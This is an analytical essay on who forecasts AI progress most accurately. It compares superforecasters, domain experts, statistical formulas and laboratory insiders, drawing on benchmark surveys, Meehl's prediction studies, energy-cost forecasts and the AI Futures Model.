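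The benchmark forecasts were good, with one clear overestimate and two underestimates. Some participants also gave 80% intervals, which contained the result 70% to 87% of the time depending on the benchmark, and 81% on average across the five. This is weaker evidence of calibration than it seems, because more than a hundred people were predicting the same five numbers.

Part of the success came from new information. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, while the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it.

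Participants did worse on consequences outside the laboratory. Only 58% of their 80% intervals for revenue contained the actual figure. The survey's starting figure was several months out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that even the more optimistic participants would have forecast only about $19 billion if they had started from the correct one. Participants also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. Being able to predict benchmark scores evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting companies' revenue or their models' risks, even a year ahead.

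### The institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave, from November and December 2025.

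One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Because the question counts the best score any model reaches, the 2026 forecast is too low, and the 2030 forecast will be too low if any model scores above 33% by then.

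The jump in score may exaggerate the progress. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2's score of 33% has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 58%. A forecaster who accounted for this noise would have put more probability on high scores, because the best of many noisy results tends to be high.

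On most questions, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts. For example, the median expert predicted 92 gigawatts of capacity in the largest class of data centres by the end of 2030 and the median superforecaster predicted 86, a difference that was not statistically significant. Where the two groups disagreed, experts usually expected more progress.

In the panel's AGI timelines from June 2026, by contrast, superforecasters gave the earlier median, 2047 compared with 2050 for experts. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and would be later if they included the chance that it comes after that or never. Three years is a small difference over such a long period, and it doesn't support the idea that superforecasters resist early dates because they don't know the technology.

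The comparison is also weak evidence about the people who train the largest models. Suppose that 10 of every 100 experts on a panel worked at leading AI companies and that all 10 expected AGI by 2030. Leaving them out would only move the median from about the 50th-earliest forecast to about the 55th, so the result would barely reflect their views. The researchers at large surveyed by AI Impacts are a third group, and their forecasts shouldn't stand in for those of company staff either.

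Good Judgment notes that in the institute's fifth wave, published in February 2026, panellists expected AI systems to overtake the best human forecasters within a few years. If that happens, the systems will still have as little feedback on ten-year questions as human forecasters do.

### What superforecasters have practised

The two conditions for skilled intuition also apply to superforecasters, who first showed their ability in a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Most of their record is on short-range political and economic questions, which meet both conditions. Such events are partly predictable, since some people consistently beat simple baselines, and forecasters soon learn the outcome and receive a score.

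This practice teaches habits that should be useful elsewhere, such as starting from how often similar events happen and choosing carefully between probabilities like 5% and 15%. But it may also teach cues that work only in some fields. Over a few months, most governments survive, most borders stay where they are and most predicted crises don't occur, so a forecaster learns to expect little change. That expectation would have worked well on most questions in the 2022 tournament, where a rule predicting no change beat individual forecasters. On AI benchmarks, it would have led forecasters to expect too little progress, as the superforecasters did. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, forecasting is another case of fractionated expertise.

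technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, separate several claims that people often treat as one. Good forecasters might beat the public, simple models, experts, or experts with classified information, and evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters clearly beat the public, whose sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But they did not beat simple models individually, and they did not beat experts. Comparisons with intelligence analysts are hard to interpret because the analysts chose which questions to answer, and some may have been working outside their own subject.

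Open forecasting websites give a larger sample of questions. In response to a claim that its users did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus analysed all the AI forecasts on its site and found that they robustly beat naive baselines. It said the claim was true only if one looks at a small subset of its questions or treats a Brier score of 0.207 as no better than tossing a coin. That score is slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

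Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. It measured how much the site's forecasts improved on a simple formula that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 0.88 points on AI questions and 1.25 on all questions. The improvement may have been smaller on AI just because those questions were harder.

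Metaculus forecasts about general AI have been much less stable. On one popular question, the median date fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It dropped sharply again in the spring of 2022, around the time Google described PaLM, a larger language model. Some of these changes may have been sensible responses to news, though PaLM mostly confirmed a trend that researchers had already published. Forecasters with a settled understanding of the subject would probably not have moved so far in both directions.

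### Forecasts over decades

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that political experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, an unusually long span for such a study. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly and rarely, to give forecasters a fair chance. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but had no such advantage in predicting changes in national borders.

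This complicates the case against specialists in Tetlock's earlier research. Specialists in nuclear weapons can't have learned to make 25-year forecasts by practising, because 25 years is most of a career and countries rarely acquire such weapons, but they still did better. A likely reason is that a weapons programme takes many years and needs reactors, enrichment plants and trained staff, which a specialist knows how to look for. Border changes often follow a war or the collapse of a government, which may leave fewer signs so far ahead. If so, the specialists' advantage came from reasoning from what they knew, not from recognising a pattern they had seen many times.

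If so, researchers could do better than generalists over a decade without having had feedback on ten-year forecasts. That would depend on whether the AI of the 2030s requires things that researchers can already see and generalists would overlook. The study doesn't show which case AI resembles. Tetlock and his colleagues picked quantities that change slowly because these are easier to predict over decades, and AI has changed much faster.

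### From three years to ten

Forecasters' accuracy over the last few years is a good guide to whom to trust about the next ten only if short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. Levermore found no evidence either way. The few old forecasts that exist are also hard to use. Open Philanthropy explains that long-range forecasts have often been too vague to score, and that even a precise one may depend on a quantity that nobody measures reliably any more. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same difficulty for disasters that could end civilisation, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

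Without knowing the correlation, we can still work out how much depends on it. Suppose we select the most accurate 10% of forecasters on three-year questions. If accuracy is normally distributed, they score about 1.75 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between three-year and ten-year accuracy is 0.3, we should expect them to be

0.3 × 1.75 ≈ 0.5

standard deviations above average on ten-year questions. This is still useful, but much less than their record suggests. The same correlation would reduce the 0.18 standard deviations that separated the groups in the 2022 tournament to about 0.05, which is too small to matter.

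One reason to expect only a modest correlation is that a forecaster can do well over one to three years by knowing the current trend and the latest results, while the outcome over ten years depends on whether the trend continues. Two people with identical short-range forecasts may disagree completely about that. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same at forecasting benchmark results as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

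People can also disagree about what benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A forecaster who shares Erdil's view can expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as Lifland expects and still think they measure only a small part of what human workers do, so next year's scores would not settle that disagreement.

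In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate participants therefore don't share a distinctive view of long-term risks that others could adopt. Nobody knows yet whose long-term estimates are right, so the result doesn't show that short-range accuracy fails to carry over to long-term forecasts.

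*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These would show which group forecasts best up to two years ahead and produce results quickly enough for people to improve. To learn about longer periods, organisers would also need to ask the same people five-year and ten-year questions now and keep the answers.

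The 2022 tournament also asked some longer-range questions, and the next group will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters' estimate was 1% and the domain experts' was 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he has, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91), which is almost no evidence.

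## What researchers can contribute besides intuition

The two conditions for skilled intuition apply only to judgments that come to mind immediately. Researchers can also forecast by extending a formula that fits past data, by using facts that outsiders don't know, or by working out why a trend is about to change. These methods don't require practice at ten-year forecasts, but they can still go wrong.

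### Why simple formulas beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The experts, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted outcomes such as academic success or whether a patient would become violent. The formulas did better in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the experts had. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues later combined many more studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. According to Kahneman and Klein, 63 of the 136 studies favoured the formula, 65 showed no difference and 8 favoured the expert.

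Kahneman and Klein attribute the experts' performance to the weak cues in most of these tasks, not to incompetence. People usually find a simple, strong cue by themselves, but a statistical analysis can detect a relationship too weak for anyone to notice. Suppose methods with a certain feature beat their rivals 55% of the time instead of 50%. Detecting that difference would take about 600 results, using the same kind of test that reveals a researcher's overconfidence. A researcher tests perhaps 90 new methods in a career, but a formula based on thousands of published comparisons could detect the difference.

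Formulas are also consistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and applied it to new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used only the clinician's own way of weighing the test results, but it gave the same answer whenever the results were the same. Suppose a clinician's underlying method has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, but half the variance in her judgments is random. Her judgments then have a correlation of only 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35, with the truth. A formula that removes the randomness would bring the correlation back to 0.5.

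### Forecasts of energy costs and social trends

Diagnosing a patient isn't much like forecasting a technology. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made a closer comparison. They took experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies, produced rival forecasts with formulas that used only earlier data, and compared both with the actual costs in 2019. Some of the formulas followed Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to its total production so far:

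cost = a × (total production)^(−b)

Each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b). If that percentage is 20%, three doublings cut the cost roughly in half. Other formulas followed Moore's law, under which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from a climate research centre, reports that the formulas' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. The experts did worse even though they may have had an advantage, since they can use information that isn't public yet. Both methods forecast costs that were too high for five of the six technologies. The forecasts covered ten years at most, and Meng and colleagues warn against generalising from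 a few related technologies.

A formula that extends a long-term cost trend can fail, as it would have for onshore wind power. Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, estimates that over about five years each doubling of production cut the cost of wind power by 35% to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate. The experts it had surveyed in 2015 also did not expect such a fast decline, even in their low-cost scenario, to which they gave a 10% chance.

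This evidence is relevant to forecasts of METR's time horizon or the ECI over a few years. AI progress, like the fall in the cost of wind power, followed a fairly steady trend and then sped up more than most people expected. The evidence is less relevant to predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Nobody has a unit that measures AI's abilities equally well at every level, as dollars do for the cost of electricity. Price records for solar panels also go back decades, but METR's series starts in 2019.

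Simple rules also did well against social scientists. The Forecasting Collaborative asked 86 teams to predict 12 measures of American society, such as life satisfaction and political polarisation (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). In May 2020 the teams received 39 months of data and forecast each of the next 12 months. The organisers compared these forecasts with a historical average, a straight-line trend, and a random walk, which assumes each value differs from the last only by chance. The teams significantly beat all three rules on just one measure. In a second tournament six months later, they did so on five.

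Comparing the teams with the best rule on each measure is a harsh standard, because nobody could know beforehand which rule that would be. The teams beat the average of the three rules on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second.

About half of the teams relied on theory or intuition without a statistical model. They were less accurate than the teams that used data, and in the first tournament they did not do significantly better than members of the public. Simple statistical models were more accurate than complicated ones. Teams that had published on a topic forecast it slightly better, but a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

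Most of these measures fluctuate rather than grow, and the forecasts covered a year at most, so the tournaments are weak evidence about how long AI trends will last. But they do suggest that researchers who predict dates by intuition alone could easily improve their forecasts by looking at the trend data first.

### Whether AI trends suit a formula

Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for building and using an algorithm in place of human judgment. The table applies them to three kinds of AI forecast.

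| Requirement | Loss of a larger model | METR's time horizon in three years | Date of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters know which variables matter | Yes, mainly model size and data | Partly, since the date stands in for compute, staff and methods | No, forecasters disagree |
| The outcome has a reliable measure | Yes | Unreliable above 16 hours | No agreed definition |
| There are many similar cases | Yes, thousands of training runs | One series since 2019 | None |
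| The benefit justifies the cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions are unlikely to change | Yes, while the method stays the same | No, the slope changed in 2024 | No |

Formulas work best for forecasting loss and worst for forecasting human-level AI. Human-level AI has no clear measure and no past cases, so people also have little to learn from, and the weakness of formulas is not a reason to prefer intuition. Any forecast of human-level AI should therefore cover a wide range.

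For a trend, a forecaster can calculate how wide the range should be at least. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon grows at a constant average rate, with independent random variation of typical size K each year. A forecaster who has m years of data and looks h years ahead will typically be wrong by

typical error = K × √(h + h²/m)

The h term under the root comes from random variation in the years ahead, and the h²/m term comes from misjudging the average rate, which matters more the further one extends the line.

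| Data the forecaster uses | Error one year ahead | Five years ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years, since 2019 | 1.1 K | 2.9 K | 4.9 K |
| 2 years, since the first reasoning models | 1.2 K | 4.2 K | 7.7 K |

Whether the older data still apply hardly matters for a forecast of next year, but it matters a great deal over ten years. The real errors are probably larger than calculated, because the calculation assumes that the average rate never changes. Experts who skip the calculation may choose ranges that are far too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that experts' technology forecasts are often seriously overconfident, and Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for energy costs in 2030 than the formulas did.

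Researchers can also supply the inputs to a formula. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl count interviewers' ratings among the data a formula can combine. Sievert and colleagues did something similar in 2024, in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customising they need, then used past technologies to turn these ratings into a likely rate of cost reduction. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs.

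In an AI version, forecasters might ask researchers how easily a program can check the answers to a task and how much suitable training data exists, since researchers learn about both in their daily work. The forecasters would then look up how fast AI has improved on similar tasks, and the researchers would not have to name a date.

### How a measurement changes a predicted date

Some forecasters combine many trends and estimates in one large model. The AI Futures Model, for example, simulates how quickly AI will take over the work of improving AI and when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will follow. One input is how fast AI systems' research taste improves as their general capabilities grow. Forecasters had set this input by judgment, which Jaffe and Sherburn replaced with a measurement from TasteVal, their test of how well AI systems design experiments and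 interpret the results.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of leading AI systems had doubled with every 4.6 points on the ECI since December 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the model, had assumed about 8 points. They replaced his figure with theirs, kept his other settings from August 2026, and ran 10,000 simulations. The median date for superintelligence moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

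They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that taste improves as fast per ECI point in frontier research as on eight small, single-GPU tasks with quick, clear scores. It also assumes that the rate since December 2025 continues, that abilities TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing worthwhile problems, improve just as fast, and that Kokotajlo's other settings are right.

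The measurement is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original value. Before December 2025, a doubling took 15.7 points, so a forecaster who used the older rate would have assumed slower improvement than Kokotajlo did. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, the multiplier grows about 8-fold a year at 4.6 points per doubling, 3.4-fold at 8 and 1.9-fold at 15.7.

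Even the acceleration in December 2025 depends on the measure. The compute multiplier reflects how quickly a system reaches a given score. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only final scores with the experts', the ratio doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. They also examined 540 of the AI systems' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The systems mostly tuned or combined known methods, as the experts did. If further gains require new ideas, the recent rate may not last.

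Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI could keep algorithmic progress going by itself. A doubling every 4.6 points raises the effective amount of experimental computation by ln 2 / 4.6, or about 0.15, per point. If AI does all the research, progress sustains itself when the return to researcher quality exceeds about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that return at 0.15 to 0.3, so progress might or might not sustain itself. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the return has to be in the upper half of that range, and even that isn't enough once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

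Researchers therefore still need judgment to estimate the inputs that nobody has measured well. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* compares the values that different people would put into Epoch AI's Direct Approach, another model of AI timelines. One input is how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Epoch AI's range was 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.09 to 0.2, and experts gave 0.15 to 0.23. Over ten years, the lowest of these rates would reduce the computation about 8-fold and the highest about 3 million-fold, so two people who use the same model can get very different dates.

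A model still has an advantage over a hunch, because a critic can change one of its assumptions and see how far the forecast date moves. Jaffe and Sherburn could make their measurement because they knew how to design and run experiments. Researchers with that skill can inform a long-range forecast without anyone having to trust their intuition about the date.

### What laboratory staff know

Staff at AI companies use systems that the public hasn't seen, and they know which training runs are under way and which ideas have failed. Outsiders learn how good a new model is when the company announces it, often weeks or months after training ends, so staff probably know this a few months before outsiders do.

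Suppose the lead is four months and staff know the best results across the industry. The second assumption is generous, because they mostly see their own company's results. In the trend calculation above, with two years of data, knowing the next four months of results would cut the typical error by about 24% for a forecast one year ahead and by about 11% for one five years ahead. The lead therefore helps much more with predicting the next release than with predicting the 2030s. Knowledge of plans may stay useful for longer. For example, an executive who knows that her company plans to spend ten times as much on training in 2028 has an advantage until the company announces the plan or changes it.

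None of this requires skill at forecasting. In the AI Digest survey, people who answered after OpenAI announced o3 made more accurate forecasts of the FrontierMath score because they had seen the news. An employee who knew o3's score a few weeks before the announcement could have made the better forecast then, and would have seemed more skilled than she was. One way to separate information from skill is to give a generalist the same facts. If the generalist's forecasts then match hers, she was ahead because of what she knew. If hers are still more accurate over many questions, she probably understands the facts better.

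Outsiders usually can't see the facts, so they have to decide how far to trust the person reporting them. Staff may own shares in the company or want to help it recruit. An outsider might think the next model has a 50% chance of being a huge advance, then hear an employee say it will be one. If employees say this before 90% of huge advances and 60% of ordinary models, the statement should raise the outsider's estimate to only 60%. If they say it before just 20% of ordinary models, it should raise the estimate to 82%.

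Some incentives lead people to understate progress. In Quartz, a researcher named Gambhir says that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs within ten years, although solar costs have already fallen that fast. A company may also hide a breakthrough from its competitors. Discounting everything staff say by a fixed amount for hype would therefore be a mistake. It is better to ask them for a specific claim about the next release and check it when the model comes out, though they often can't answer without breaking confidentiality.

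### Noticing that a trend is about to break

Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows he broke his leg this morning. The friend should ignore the formula because a broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, the friend is sure it happened, and its effect is obvious.

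Researchers can easily see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. The clinicians in Meehl's review were free to look for exceptions and had extra information, but they still did worse than the formulas. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no forecasts. It gets five genuine exceptions wrong and 80% of the other 95 cases right, for a total of 76. A researcher spots all five exceptions but also overrules the formula in 15 ordinary cases. She gains 5 correct answers from the exceptions and 3 from the ordinary cases but loses 12, so her total is 72. If she had overruled the formula in only five ordinary cases, she would have got 78 right, two more than the formula.

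Researchers have some advantage in spotting exceptions. Kahneman and Klein regard recognising an unusual situation as a mark of expertise. This differs from feeling confident because the expert is noticing a departure from a familiar pattern, not judging her own state of mind. Someone who has watched hundreds of training runs may well know that a new result is extraordinary. But while everyone knows that a broken leg will probably keep someone from going to the cinema, nobody has comparable knowledge of how a new training method will affect the pace of AI progress over five years.

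It is hard to judge how much difference a change in conditions will make, even when everyone knows about it. The social scientists who made forecasts in May 2020 knew about the pandemic, but on many measures they predicted too little change, and they seem to have stayed too close to the latest figures. Teams that took part in both tournaments forecast the period from November 2020 to April 2021 twice. Their second forecasts, made with six more months of data, had about 22% less error. Teams that joined only for the second tournament did just as well as the returning teams, so the improvement probably came from the data, not from practice. After an apparent break in an AI trend, a few months of new results may likewise be more informative than an expert's opinion of what the break means.

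Researchers can guard against seeing too many exceptions by listing them in advance. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and each member takes two minutes to write down why. A group of researchers could imagine that it is 2030 and that progress on METR's tasks stopped in 2028. They might write that companies could not get enough electricity, or that reinforcement learning never worked on tasks without a clear score. Outsiders could then watch for signs of these problems, though people who supervise an algorithm tend to become less vigilant.

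### Which results should change a forecast

Technical knowledge can also help people decide in advance which evidence should change their minds. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms. For example, doubling the computation and halving the amount that algorithms need increases effective compute fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in a two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

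They then asked how the answer would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended research projects that take a month.

| Chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition removed most of the disagreement, which suggests that the groups differed mainly over whether AI would reach that level. If the superforecasters' two medians were one person's beliefs, that person could put the chance of AI reaching it at 0.08/0.18, or 44%, at most. The same calculation with the experts' medians gives a limit of 98%. These limits are only a rough guide, because medians from different people don't have to be consistent with each other.

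Both groups thought they would learn little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. One participant doubted that the benchmark captures novelty and open-ended planning, which seem important for speeding up research. Only someone who knows what RE-Bench contains can make this objection, but a generalist can use it once it is written down.

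The expert group thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Perhaps they trusted a measured result more than a panel's opinion.

The superforecasters and experts agreed about evaluations but not about the effects on society. The survey included questions about extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every such event, and the experts' was above 18%. A large gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention. Researchers' technical knowledge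 is less useful for these forecasts because knowing how to train models gives little insight into how fast countries can build power stations.

The sample was small and included few machine learning researchers. Only five of the eight experts had an advanced degree in a relevant field or research experience in machine learning. Participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. A larger group of people who train models for a living might well choose different evaluations.
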